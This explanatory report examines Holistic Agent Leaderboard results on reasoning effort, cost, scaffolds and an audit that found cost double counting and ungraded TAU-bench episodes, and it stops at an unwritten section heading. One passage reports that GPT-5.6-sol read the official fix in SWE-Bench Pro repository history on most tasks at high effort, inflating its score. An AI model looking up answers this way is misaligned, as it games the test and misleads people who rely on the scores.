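# Reasoning effort, cost and reliability in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

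## Reasoning effort and accuracy: the 2025 result and later tests

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) is a Princeton-led project that ran AI agents on nine benchmarks, or sets of test tasks, under one shared testing system. An agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. The prompts, tools and control code around the model make up its scaffold. Some of the scaffolds were written for a single benchmark, while HAL's own generalist scaffold ran almost unchanged on several. Accuracy is the share of a benchmark's tasks that an agent solves, or its average score where tasks earn partial credit.

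HAL also ran some models at two levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much text a model may write to itself before it answers or acts. The abstract of the project's paper, *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), lists as a surprising insight that higher reasoning effort reduced agents' accuracy "in the majority of runs". One would expect higher effort to improve accuracy, because it gives a model more room to work before it acts. The version published under the same title at the ICLR conference (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) keeps the sentence from the abstract. The body of the paper makes the weaker claim that higher effort gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of 36 comparisons.

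### The 36 comparisons

Each comparison holds the model, the scaffold and the benchmark fixed and changes only the setting. For Anthropic's Claude models the two settings are no reasoning and a budget of 4,096 tokens (word fragments). For OpenAI's o4-mini they are "low" and "high", whose budgets OpenAI does not publish. The leaderboards in the paper's appendix list the accuracy of each agent's best run, which is enough to rebuild all 36 changes. Ten of them, from the largest fall to the largest rise:

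| Benchmark | Scaffold | Model | Lower effort | Higher effort | Change (points) | Change (tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAU-bench Airline (50 customer-service tasks) | Generalist | Opus 4.1 | 54.0% | 32.0% | −22.0 | −11 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (45 papers to reproduce) | CORE-Agent | Sonnet 3.7 | 35.6% | 24.4% | −11.2 | −5 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | CORE-Agent | Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | −8.9 | −4 |
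| SWE-bench Verified Mini (50 software bugs) | SWE-Agent | o4-mini | 54.0% | 50.0% | −4.0 | −2 |
| Online Mind2Web (300 tasks on live websites) | Browser-Use | Sonnet 4 | 40.0% | 39.3% | −0.7 | −2 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | SWE-Agent | Opus 4.1 | 54.0% | 54.0% | 0 | 0 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | Generalist | Sonnet 3.7 | 31.1% | 37.8% | +6.7 | +3 |
| ScienceAgentBench (102 data-analysis tasks) | Self-Debug | Sonnet 3.7 | 22.6% | 30.4% | +7.8 | +8 |
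| CORE-Bench Hard | Generalist | o4-mini | 15.6% | 35.6% | +20.0 | +9 |
| USACO (307 programming problems) | Episodic + Semantic | o4-mini | 30.9% | 58.0% | +27.1 | +83 |

Most of the changes are much smaller than the ones at either end. Of the 36, 24 are four points or less, the median is zero, and the mean is a gain of 0.4 points. By model they divide like this:

| Model | Fell | Tied | Rose | Mean change (points) | Mean without TAU-bench |
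|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 4 | 2 | 6 | +4.1 | +4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 6 | 0 | 6 | −0.8 | +0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6 | 1 | 3 | −2.4 | −0.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| All | 17 | 4 | 15 | +0.4 | +1.6 |

Only o4-mini has a clear average gain, and most of that gain comes from the two comparisons at the bottom of the first table. Opus 4.1 did not improve in seven of ten comparisons, but a single benchmark accounts for nearly all of its average loss.

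### How much the count can bear

The abstract incorrectly says that higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in the majority of runs. Accuracy fell in 17 of 36 cases (47%), and the count reaches 21 only if the four ties are included. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) repeats this small error when it cites the leaderboard.

The appendix also includes twelve effort pairs that the paper's figure leaves out, including runs of Claude Opus 4 and the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B. Accuracy rose with more effort in six of these, fell in three and tied in three. Counting them, accuracy fell in 20 of 48 pairs, or 42%. One of the twelve results is suspect. On GAIA, a set of questions that need web search, Opus 4 under the generalist scaffold scored 30.3% without reasoning and 64.8% with it. The same model without reasoning reached 57.6% under another scaffold, so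 a fault in the lower run seems about as likely as a real benefit of that size.

On a benchmark of 50 tasks, a four-point change in accuracy is two tasks, which could also be due to chance. If an agent solves a share p of n tasks, the standard error of that share is √(p(1 − p)/n), and the error of the difference between two such runs is about 1.4 times as large. With p at one half and n at 50, the standard error is 7 points for one run and 10 for the difference, so the runs have to differ by almost 20 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation at the usual 95% level. This somewhat overstates the error, because both settings were tested on the same tasks. A paired test uses only the tasks on which the two runs disagree; if they disagreed on ten of the 50, the error would be √10/50, or about 6 points. The leaderboards do not list the number of disagreements, but it should be possible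 to work it out from the released logs.

By the cruder measure, three of the 36 changes exceed two standard errors. They are o4-mini's gains on USACO (seven standard errors) and on CORE-Bench with the generalist scaffold (a little over two), and Opus 4.1's loss on TAU-bench (also a little over two). Among 36 comparisons, one or two would pass that threshold by chance, so if forced to choose, I would put weight only on o4-mini's gain on USACO.

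The overall count is not decisive either. A fair coin flipped 36 times comes up heads at least 21 times about one time in five. Even this comparison overstates the evidence, because the count of 21 includes all four ties, and ties can occur by chance on small benchmarks. Without the ties, accuracy fell in 17 comparisons and rose in 15, and a fair coin flipped 32 times comes up heads at least 17 times 43% of the time. The comparisons are also not independent, because they share four models and nine sets of tasks.

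Accuracy fell in all three TAU-bench comparisons, by 22, 12 and 4 points, and all three used the generalist scaffold. Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, found that the grader had scored only 51% of that scaffold's episodes on this benchmark, and that the rest were recorded as failures. If one effort setting left more episodes ungraded than the other, the result would look like a loss of accuracy. Without TAU-bench, accuracy was equal or lower in 18 of 33 comparisons, with 14 falls and 4 ties, and rose in the other 15.

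Treating the 36 changes as independent gives a 95% interval of roughly −2 to +3 points for the mean, so the data are hard to reconcile with a large, general benefit from the higher setting. For these models and scaffolds, more effort did not reliably increase the number of tasks solved, but the data do not show that it lowers accuracy.

### Why more effort might lower accuracy

Some of the falls in accuracy may still be real. The usual explanation is overthinking, where an agent plans at length when it should act and observe the result. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Danger of Overthinking*, using 19 models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. They had Claude Sonnet 3.5 read about 3,900 records of agents' work and score each from 0 to 10 for how strongly the agent preferred internal reasoning to feedback from the environment. Claude had no information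 about whether the fix had succeeded. Models with higher scores resolved fewer issues. Among reasoning models, each extra point was associated with a success rate about eight percentage points lower.

This is a correlation across models, and weaker models may both overthink and fail. Cuadron and colleagues also ran OpenAI's o1 at two effort settings. The higher setting scored higher, 29.1% to 21.0%, so there was no loss for overthinking to explain. The higher setting also had a lower average overthinking score, 2.43 against 2.77, so overthinking in their sense is not the same as high effort.

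*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence that longer reasoning can reduce accuracy, using tasks built to test this. In one task, the prompt mentions an apple and an orange, adds irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asks how many fruits there are. The answer is always two. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90%. It fell to about 80% when the distraction was snippets of Python code. When the researchers raised the effort setting on OpenAI's o3, its accuracy held steady with the probability statements and improved with the code.

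A further experiment let the models choose how much to write and ranked five answers to each question from shortest to longest. With five distractions in the prompt, DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from 70% for the shortest answers to 30% for the longest. The extra length may not have caused the errors, since a confused model may write more. Gema and colleagues found no comparable decline on standard arithmetic benchmarks. An agent's working context is full of irrelevant text, such as web pages and error messages, so the effect could plausibly carry over to agents, but none of these tasks involved an agent using tools.

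Overthinking is a doubtful explanation for four of the 17 cases in which accuracy fell with more reasoning, because the leaderboard's token counts show that the agent did not write appreciably more. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, Sonnet 3.7 wrote 0.55 million tokens without reasoning and only 0.16 million with it, while its accuracy fell from 16.7% to 13.1%. Opus 4.1 wrote nearly the same amount at both settings on ScienceAgentBench. o4-mini wrote less at high effort than at low on both TAU-bench and SWE-bench Verified Mini under SWE-Agent. Liu showed that the logging counted some model calls twice, so small differences in these counts mean little, but double counting could not produce the more than threefold gap on AssistantBench.

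Scaffolds are another possible explanation. On three benchmarks, the same models ran at both effort settings under two scaffolds. With higher effort on CORE-Bench, Sonnet 3.7 lost 11.2 points under CORE-Agent, the scaffold written for that benchmark, but gained 6.7 under the generalist scaffold. Opus 4.1 lost 8.9 and 2.3 points respectively, and o4-mini gained 8.9 and 20.0. All three models responded better to effort under the generalist scaffold, which is consistent with CORE-Agent being poorly suited to reasoning models. But CORE-Bench covers only 45 papers, and on the other two benchmarks the effect of effort differs between scaffolds by six points or less, in both directions.

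How a scaffold passes tool requests can matter more than the effort setting. When Cuadron and colleagues let o1 at high effort use its built-in format for calling tools, its success rate rose from 29.1% to 47.7%, more than twice the gain from low to high effort. They doubt that the format explains the whole increase, and on a separate tool-use benchmark the improvement was smaller, from 36% to 41%. Prompts may also matter. Kapoor and colleagues list an earlier test of Opus 4.1 with reasoning on TAU-bench Airline whose prompt included added instructions for using reasoning alongside tools, whereas the generalist scaffold relies on general-purpose prompts.

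The design cannot isolate the effect of budget size. Every Claude comparison is between no reasoning and one small budget, while every o4-mini comparison is between less reasoning and more. Model family, budget size and whether reasoning was on at the lower setting all vary together, so any of them could explain o4-mini's better record.

### Measurements on newer models

The pattern mostly does not hold for models from mid-2026. Sun and colleagues ran eight of them at several effort settings, using a fixed scaffold and one attempt per task at each setting, on command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) and a sample of software issues from SWE-Bench Pro. They also analysed published results from DeepSWE, a set of long software tasks with four attempts per task at each setting. The table compares the lowest setting that has reasoning switched on with the highest setting in their own runs. The DeepSWE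 figures are the estimated chance of success within two attempts at the same setting. They exclude a higher setting, "max", at which DeepSWE also tested the GPT-5.6 models and Claude Sonnet 5.

| Model | Terminal-Bench 2.1 (89 tasks) | SWE-Bench Pro, corrected (44 tasks) | DeepSWE (113 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 49.4% → 70.8% | 47.7% → 56.8% | 2.8% → 70.6% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 65.2% → 74.2% | 50.0% → 61.4% | 34.7% → 72.0% |
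| GPT-5.6-sol | 76.4% → 82.0% | 59.1% → 59.1% | 59.6% → 79.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.3% → 75.3% | 56.8% → 50.0% | 43.8% → 64.2% |
| GLM-5.2 | 71.9% → 71.9% | 54.5% → 43.2% | 52.7% → 61.5% |
| Inkling | 31.5% → 37.1% | 25.0% → 54.5% | – |
| Kimi K3 | 77.5% → 73.0% | 54.5% → 70.5% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56.2% → 69.7% | 54.5% → 72.7% | – |

On Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, accuracy rose with higher reasoning effort in 11 of 16 comparisons, stayed the same in two and fell in three. These results come from single attempts on small samples, with margins of error of about ten points either way on Terminal-Bench and more on SWE-Bench Pro, so any one comparison is as uncertain as its 2025 counterpart. The DeepSWE results are the most reliable of the three because they come from repeated attempts. All five models improved on that benchmark, by 9 to 68 points.

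In the original SWE-Bench Pro, the repository's history can contain the official fix. GPT-5.6-sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at the highest setting tested, and its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3%. When Sun and colleagues corrected this by removing the history and restricting network access, the model scored 59.1% at both settings. Much of the apparent gain from reasoning therefore came from looking up the answer more often. Cost rules can distort the comparison in the other direction. This benchmark counts a correct solution as a failure if it costs more than $5, which penalises expensive settings whatever the quality of the reasoning.

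Accuracy also does not rise with every increase in effort. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 tasks at its "high" setting and 73 at the next one up, where it failed eight tasks it had solved at "high" and solved five it had failed. On DeepSWE, Claude Sonnet 5 solved 90 tasks at least once in four attempts at "high", and 85 at the next setting. Such losses are common, but Sun and colleagues report that they occur at rates comparable to chance, and do not present them as proof that more effort made those tasks harder.

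Their figures are also relevant to the small-budget explanation. Six models ran corrected SWE-Bench Pro both with reasoning off and at low effort; three scored higher at low effort and three scored lower. The 2025 Claude comparisons were also mixed, with accuracy falling in 13, rising in 9 and staying the same in 2 when the model used a little reasoning. AIME 2026, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, gives a clearer example. Each model had ten attempts per problem, without tools. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 79.7% with reasoning off, 72.3% at low effort and 97.3% at the highest setting tested. The intervals for the first two scores overlap, and "low" may not correspond to 4,096 tokens. Still, a test that compared only the first two settings would have missed nearly all of the benefit, and the 2025 Claude tests were designed in much the same way.

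Smaller studies mostly agree that more effort helps, though there are exceptions depending on the task. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026), which tests how agents search for working tools, found gains for both models it examined. With more effort, Gemini 3.1 Pro went from completing 3.40 of five tasks to 5.00 in the basic version, and from 1.25 to 4.90 in a harder one. *ARES* (2026), which proposes choosing the effort separately for each step, found that using low effort at every step significantly degraded performance across a group of agent tasks. These included TAU-bench, the benchmark with the largest accuracy drops in the 2025 result. However, *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) tested Kimi K3 at four effort settings on four benchmarks and found that success did not always rise with effort.

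*Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) examined a different kind of failure, in which an agent changes code in response to a report of a bug that does not exist. GPT-5.4 mini correctly left the code alone in 61.5% of cases at low effort and 65.8% at the highest of four settings, a difference well within the margin of error of about seven points. Changing the prompt made a larger difference, which suggests that explicit permission to do nothing matters more than extra reasoning.

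## Cost and scaffolds: the 2025 figures and the 2026 corrections

Higher reasoning effort usually costs more, so whether it is worth using depends on price as well as accuracy. Kapoor and colleagues logged the dollar cost of every run and plotted it against accuracy for each benchmark. An outside audit in 2026 found that about half of the costs it checked were exactly double the correct amount. Many of the published cost differences are much larger than a factor of two, but some are not.

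### The accuracy–cost frontier

An agent is on the Pareto frontier if no other agent, or mix of agents, achieves higher accuracy for the same money or less. Mixing means choosing at random between two agents for each task. If agent A handles a share q of the tasks and agent B the rest, the expected cost is q·c(A) + (1 − q)·c(B), and the expected accuracy is weighted the same way. Every such mix lies on the straight line between A and B, so the frontier is the upper edge of the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all the points. Kapoor and colleagues also include the origin, because deploying no agent costs nothing and solves no tasks.

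Mixing rules out some agents that would otherwise look efficient. On CORE-Bench, GPT-5 with CORE-Agent solved 26.7% of the tasks for $31.76, and no single agent solved more for less. But a mix could assign 59% of the tasks to o4-mini at high effort with the generalist scaffold (35.6% for $45.37) and the rest to DeepSeek V3.1 with CORE-Agent (20.0% for $12.55). This mix would solve about 29% of the tasks for about the same cost as the GPT-5 agent, which is therefore off the frontier.

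Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier for seven of the nine benchmarks, and GPT-5 and o4-mini at low effort were each on it for four. Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier for one of the eight benchmarks it was tested on. Kapoor and colleagues left it out of Online Mind2Web because they estimated that the runs would cost about $20,000. On average, fewer than a third of the models tested on a benchmark were on its frontier.

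An agent can be on the frontier even if it solves few of the tasks. The hull starts at the origin, so it always includes the agent with the most accuracy per dollar. On ScienceAgentBench, Gemini 2.0 Flash was on the frontier with 12.8% accuracy for $0.19, while o3 scored 33.3% for $11.69.

The most expensive run was rarely the most accurate. Kapoor and colleagues report that it was on the cost-accuracy frontier on only one of nine benchmarks, and the leaderboards in their appendix suggest that even this count is too high. The one benchmark is probably CORE-Bench, but the most expensive run there, Opus 4.1 with reasoning, cost $510 and scored 42.2%, while the same model without reasoning cost $412 and had the highest accuracy, 51.1%. On AssistantBench, Opus 4.1 with reasoning cost $780 and scored 13.8%, while o3 cost $15 and scored 38.8%.

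Opus 4.1 compares better when cost is measured in tokens instead of dollars. It is on the frontier of accuracy and token use on three of eight benchmarks. Much of its dollar cost comes from its price, which is $15 per million input tokens and $75 per million output tokens, against $1.25 and $10 for GPT-5. Prices also change quickly. OpenAI had cut the price of o3 by 80% since its release, and the HAL page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* lists Opus 4.5 at $5 and $25, a third of the price of Opus 4.1. With CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 cost $169 on CORE-Bench, while Opus 4.1 cost $412. At Opus 4.1's prices, the Opus 4.5 run would have cost $507. If HAL logged both runs in the same way, Opus 4.5 was cheaper only because Anthropic charged less for it.

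The published costs also leave out the caching discount that providers give on input they have recently processed. An agent typically resends its whole history at every step, so the discount could be considerable. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this omission for SWE-Agent, which uses caching but appears on the leaderboard at full token prices.

### Cost per solved task

Dividing the cost of a run by the number of tasks it solved makes the trade-off between effort and money easier to see. On the 45 tasks of CORE-Bench, two agents moved in opposite directions:

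| Agent | Reasoning effort | Tasks solved | Total cost | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1, CORE-Agent | None | 23 | $412.42 | $17.93 |
| Opus 4.1, CORE-Agent | High | 19 | $509.95 | $26.84 |
| o4-mini, generalist | Low | 7 | $22.50 | $3.21 |
| o4-mini, generalist | High | 16 | $45.37 | $2.84 |

For Opus 4.1, reasoning added $98 to the bill and the agent solved four fewer tasks. For o4-mini, the higher setting doubled the bill but more than doubled the number of solved tasks, at a cost of about $2.54 for each of the nine extra tasks. Either change in accuracy could be due to chance, as with most of the effort comparisons.

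### Task-specific and generalist scaffolds

The choice of scaffold can change the cost far more than the effort setting does. On Online Mind2Web, GPT-5 with SeeAct, a scaffold that works from screenshots, scored 42.3% for $171. Claude Sonnet 4 with Browser-Use, which automates a browser, scored 40.0% for $1,577. Kapoor and colleagues use this ninefold gap to illustrate the effect of scaffolds, but the two agents also run different models. With the model held fixed, Sonnet 4 cost 6.4 times as much with Browser-Use as with SeeAct and scored 3.3 points higher, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5 cost 4.3 times as much with Browser-Use and scored ten points lower.

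Claude models scored higher with the Browser-Use scaffold, and most OpenAI models scored higher with SeeAct. GPT-4.1 was an exception, scoring 36.3% with Browser-Use and 30.3% with SeeAct.

Kapoor and colleagues also compared scaffolds written for one benchmark with their own generalist scaffold. The task-specific scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 pairs on CORE-Bench and in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini. The SWE-bench result is much stronger, with an average lead of 27 points. On CORE-Bench the average lead was about four points, or two tasks, and if each pair were decided by a coin flip, the task-specific scaffold would still win at least nine of the 12 about 7% of the time.

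Even the large gap on SWE-bench is hard to attribute to the generalist scaffold's generality. Opus 4.1 with reasoning scored 54% with SWE-Agent and 46% with the generalist scaffold, but o3 fell from 46% to zero and GPT-4.1 from 44% to 2%. The o3 agent spent $586 without fixing any bugs, probably because of some incompatibility with the scaffold.

Results differ between two benchmarks outside the paper's main comparison. On ScienceAgentBench, the task-specific scaffold was more accurate and cheaper in all seven matched pairs listed in the appendix. On GAIA, the generalist scaffold was ahead in six of nine pairs. Sonnet 3.7 with reasoning, for example, scored 64.2% using the generalist scaffold and 35.8% using Open Deep Research, a scaffold built for web research. Whether a specialised scaffold helps therefore seems to depend on the scaffold and the benchmark.

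The generalist scaffold cost less in 20 of the 24 pairs on CORE-Bench and SWE-bench. Some of this saving came from inexpensive runs that mostly failed. With o4-mini at high effort on SWE-bench, the generalist run cost $32 and fixed one bug, while the SWE-Agent run cost $248 and fixed 25, or about $10 per bug.

### The CORE-Bench rerun and HAL's pause

CORE-Agent later lost its lead to Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. In late November 2025 HAL published a score of 42% for Claude Opus 4.5 with CORE-Agent. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then showed the team that the model did much better with Claude Code. On 3 December, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, Sayash Kapoor reported that the model scored 78% with Claude Code, and 95% after the team corrected the grading.

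The scores in the table are from the automatic grader, and the costs are from HAL's leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard*. The CORE-Agent figures for the two Sonnet models come from runs with reasoning, which scored higher than those without.

| Model | Accuracy, CORE-Agent | Accuracy, Claude Code | Cost per solved task, CORE-Agent | Cost per solved task, Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% | $8.89 | $2.49 |
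| Sonnet 4.5 | 44.4% | 62.2% | $4.62 | $2.44 |
| Sonnet 4 | 33.3% | 46.7% | $6.70 | $3.12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% | $17.93 | $17.46 |

Opus 4.5's gain of 36 points is more than three standard errors. The other three differences could each be due to chance on 45 tasks. Kapoor was unsure of the cause but suggested that Anthropic may have tuned its 4.5 models to work well with Claude Code, or that CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, which helped weaker models, may hold back stronger ones. With CORE-Agent alone, Opus 4.5 looked weaker than its predecessor. Either explanation would be a problem for HAL's design, which assumed that one scaffold could compare many models fairly.

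The rise from 78% to 95% came from correcting errors in the benchmark. The grader accepted answers within a 95% prediction interval computed from three runs of each paper's code. When the three runs gave identical results, the interval had zero width, so the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. Other questions had more than one reasonable reading. The benchmark team checked eight affected answers by hand, accepted them all, and removed a ninth task because its dataset was no longer online. That left 42 of 44 tasks solved.

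Nobody regraded the other agents in this way, so the 95% can't be compared with their scores. Kapoor notes that such errors appear mostly with capable agents, but in some of the earlier runs, including those with Opus 4.1 and o4-mini, the agents may also have solved a few more tasks than the leaderboard shows.

HAL later stopped adding new models. According to a note on its *TAU-bench Airline* page, the team is concentrating on reliability instead. In their paper, Kapoor and colleagues had planned two more years of new benchmarks, updated models and stronger scaffolds. The code repository was archived in July 2026, so HAL has no accuracy or cost figures for the models released that summer.

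### Liu's audit

Liu recomputed parts of the leaderboard in late 2026 from the logs that HAL had released, without running any agent or calling any model. The audit found three errors in HAL. It also covered τ²-bench, a successor to TAU-bench with its own leaderboard. Rescoring old τ²-bench files with newer grading code lowered four scores by 59 to 82 points without producing an error message.

Liu reported the HAL errors on 3 September 2026. A HAL maintainer replied on 7 October that the team had reproduced all three, and the leaderboard now carries notices dated 5 October. As of 3 November, the team had not recalculated the costs or changed the archived results.

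HAL overstated the cost of many runs because it counted some model calls twice. Its logging tool can record one call both in a wrapper library and in the provider's software that the wrapper calls. Both entries carry the same response and token count, and HAL added up every entry. Liu compared those totals with totals over the outermost entries only. The reported cost was exactly double in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. Over all the runs with usable data, HAL's total was 36.5% too high.

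The doubling depends on the scaffold and the provider, so it affects cost comparisons in a way that a uniform doubling would not. On SciCode, a set of programming problems from scientific research, Liu found that costs were correct for all ten runs of a scaffold that prompts the model once, but roughly doubled for most runs of the other two scaffolds. Comparisons between scaffolds are therefore especially likely to be wrong.

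Cost differences well above a factor of two remain even after allowing for double counting. Opus 4.1 with reasoning cost 51 times as much as o3 on AssistantBench, so halving its cost would not bring it near the frontier. Liu did not check the Online Mind2Web logs. Even if HAL counted only the Browser-Use calls twice, the ninefold gap there would still be more than fourfold, and Sonnet 4 would still cost three times as much with Browser-Use as with SeeAct.

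Exactly which models are on the frontier is less certain. If HAL doubled the reported cost of GPT-5's run on CORE-Bench but not those of its neighbours, the run actually cost $15.88, and GPT-5 belongs on the frontier after all. The finding that the generalist scaffold is cheaper is also doubtful. In ten of the 12 CORE-Bench pairs, the costs differ by less than a factor of two. The savings are larger on SWE-bench, but the missing cache discount inflates SWE-Agent's costs there.

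The figures for cost per solved task on CORE-Bench are also uncertain, because Liu does not list which of that benchmark's rows are doubled. If only one of two runs with the same model and scaffold was doubled, the direction of the change between them could be wrong. The TAU-bench leaderboard gives some reason to suspect this. With Tool-Calling, a scaffold written for that benchmark, the leaderboard lists Opus 4.1 at $69.78 without reasoning and $149.98 with it, but Liu found that the second run actually cost $74.99. Sonnet 3.7 shows a similar jump, from $15.45 to $31.94. Both jumps are consistent with HAL having double-counted only the runs with reasoning.

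If the same doubling affected only Opus 4.1's reasoning run on CORE-Bench, reasoning lowered its cost per solved task from $17.93 to $13.42 instead of raising it to $26.84. For o4-mini, the small improvement from $3.21 to $2.84 would become an increase if only the low-effort run was doubled. Opus 4.1 was more expensive than o4-mini in every case. Even if only Opus 4.1's costs were doubled, it still cost nearly three times as much per solved task at the lower settings and almost five times as much at the higher ones.

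On TAU-bench Airline, the agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline. The benchmark scores a conversation only if the agent calls a tool that ends the episode, such as a transfer to a human, or the customer replies with a stop signal. HAL's generalist scaffold works through the task in its own loop, sends one closing message and exits. Unless the scaffold had transferred the customer, the simulated customer usually did not reply with the stop signal, so the grader never ran and HAL recorded a failure. As a result, the grader scored only about half of the generalist's episodes, compared with 98% of Tool-Calling's.

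Liu replayed the agents' recorded actions in the benchmark's environment and applied the benchmark's scoring rule to the missing episodes. On the 41 tasks whose solution reads or changes the airline's database, the generalist scaffold's accuracy rose from 0.30 to 0.43. Across the nine models run with both scaffolds, the generalist had trailed the other scaffold by 13 points, and after the correction the two were tied.

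| Model | Tool-Calling, regraded | Generalist, as published | Generalist, all episodes graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.44 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| o3 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| o4-mini | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
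| GPT-4.1 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.27 |

Most of the gain from regrading comes from tasks that only read the database. An agent can pass these by leaving the data unchanged, so the regrading may reward some agents for doing nothing. But the benchmark applies the same rule to every scaffold, and the generalist scaffold also rose from 0.28 to 0.33 on tasks that require a change. In all 23 newly passed episodes on those tasks, the agent had made the required change. The generalist still trails for seven of the nine models, mostly by a few points, which is too small a gap to distinguish from zero with one or two runs per model.

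So the TAU-bench results no longer support the view that a general scaffold reduces accuracy by much. The SWE-bench and CORE-Bench comparisons don't depend on this grader, so their results are unchanged, though the reservations above about what they show still apply.

The audit also weakens the evidence for the largest falls in accuracy at higher reasoning effort. Liu pools the runs at both effort settings, so the regraded scores do not directly show the effect of effort. But HAL later ran the same three models at both settings with Tool-Calling, where the grader almost always worked. Accuracy rose with higher effort for all three, from 50% to 52% for Opus 4.1, from 44% to 52% for Sonnet 3.7, and from 36% to 56% for o4-mini. With the generalist scaffold, it had fallen for all three. These are single runs on 50 tasks, but they suggest that the scaffold or the missing grades contributed more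 to the falls than the extra reasoning did.

To score an episode, TAU-bench's grader performs the correct actions in the agent's environment, and HAL saved those actions as if the agent had taken them. Liu found the grader's actions in 68% of the 2,334 public airline records. In 58 records, the saved list shows a complete correct solution even though the agent called no tools. The grader's actions are not always at the end of the list, so cutting the last few entries does not reliably remove them. On tasks whose correct solution has at least two actions, replaying the saved list reproduced the recorded score in 70% of cases, and in 92% after Liu removed the grader's actions.

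## Reliability: from reading agents' logs to repeating their runs

Accuracy and cost show how many tasks an agent solved and at what price, but not how it solved them or whether it would solve them again. Kapoor and colleagues had a language model read agents' logs to see how the agents worked. A smaller group from the same project later ran agents five times on each task to see whether the results would repeat.

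### What the logs showed

The log analysis used Docent, a tool from the research organisation Transluce that searches agents' logs for a described behaviour. GPT-5 judged 1,634 transcripts, each recording one attempt at a task, from AssistantBench, CORE-Bench and SciCode. It followed rubrics for six behaviours: breaking an instruction, failing with a tool, running into an obstacle in the environment, recovering from an error, checking a result and taking a shortcut. The rubrics differ by benchmark. For example, an agent "verified" its answer on AssistantBench if it confirmed the key result with a second source, and on SciCode if it wrote a test for its own code and passed it.

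The researchers checked samples of 31 to 49 flags by hand for each of three rubrics. They agreed with 87% of the flags for broken instructions on AssistantBench, 94% of those on TAU-bench, and all of the flags for verification on CORE-Bench. These figures measure precision, the share of flags that are right. They do not measure how many cases GPT-5 missed, and the published checks do not cover SciCode.

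The table gives the share of failed attempts and of successful attempts that had each problem. Agents fully solved fewer than 10% of SciCode tasks, so a SciCode attempt counts as successful if the agent solved any part of the task.

| Problem | AssistantBench (failed / successful) | SciCode (failed / successful) | CORE-Bench (failed / successful) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke an explicit instruction | 67% / 45% | 11% / 0% | 63% / 28% |
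| At least one tool failure | 32% / 25% | 98% / 100% | 90% / 84% |
| Obstacle in the environment | 56% / 2% | 44% / 28% | 40% / 11% |

Agents broke an instruction in more than 60% of failed attempts on AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, but also in many successful ones. Under the CORE-Bench rubric, a violation is an answer file with the wrong labels or data types, which one would expect the grader to reject. Yet GPT-5 flagged 28% of successful attempts, which suggests that either the grader was lenient or GPT-5 flagged some attempts wrongly. The human checks did not cover this rubric.

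Nearly every SciCode attempt and most CORE-Bench attempts included a tool failure, whether or not they succeeded, so a tool failure on either benchmark is a poor predictor of the outcome. The large gap for obstacles on AssistantBench comes mostly from how the rubric defines them. It applies only when the agent never gives a final answer, for example because the browser crashed, and an agent without an answer can hardly succeed.

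Agents that checked their work succeeded more often. The success rates with and without verification were 77% and 55% on AssistantBench, 50% and 27% on SciCode, and 30% and 27% on CORE-Bench. In the appendix, success rates with self-correction are 1.47 to 2.97 times those without it, lower than the "1.5x and 4x" in the main text.

Kapoor and colleagues also fitted a logistic regression, which models the log of the odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), as a sum of terms for the benchmark, model, task, length of the attempt and each behaviour. With the other terms held fixed, the odds of success were 1.87 times as high when the agent verified its work (95% interval 1.39 to 2.53) and 1.58 times as high when it corrected itself. Kirgis (2025), in *A Few Insights from the Analysis of Over 2,000 AI Agent Logs*, wrote that agents that verified their work were "nearly twice as likely to succeed", but 1.87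 is a ratio of odds, not probabilities. If an agent has a 30% chance of solving a task, multiplying its odds by 1.87 raises that chance to 44%, which is about 1.5 times as high.

These are correlations, although the appendix labels the regression "causal inference results". Controlling for the model and the task does not remove the difference between an agent that has found a plausible answer to check and one that is stuck with nothing to check. Some rubrics also require partial success, since the SciCode agent's own test has to pass and self-correction counts only if the correction works. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that establishing causes would require saving the state at each failure, fixing the error and replaying the rest, which was beyond their budget.

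### Shortcuts and costly mistakes

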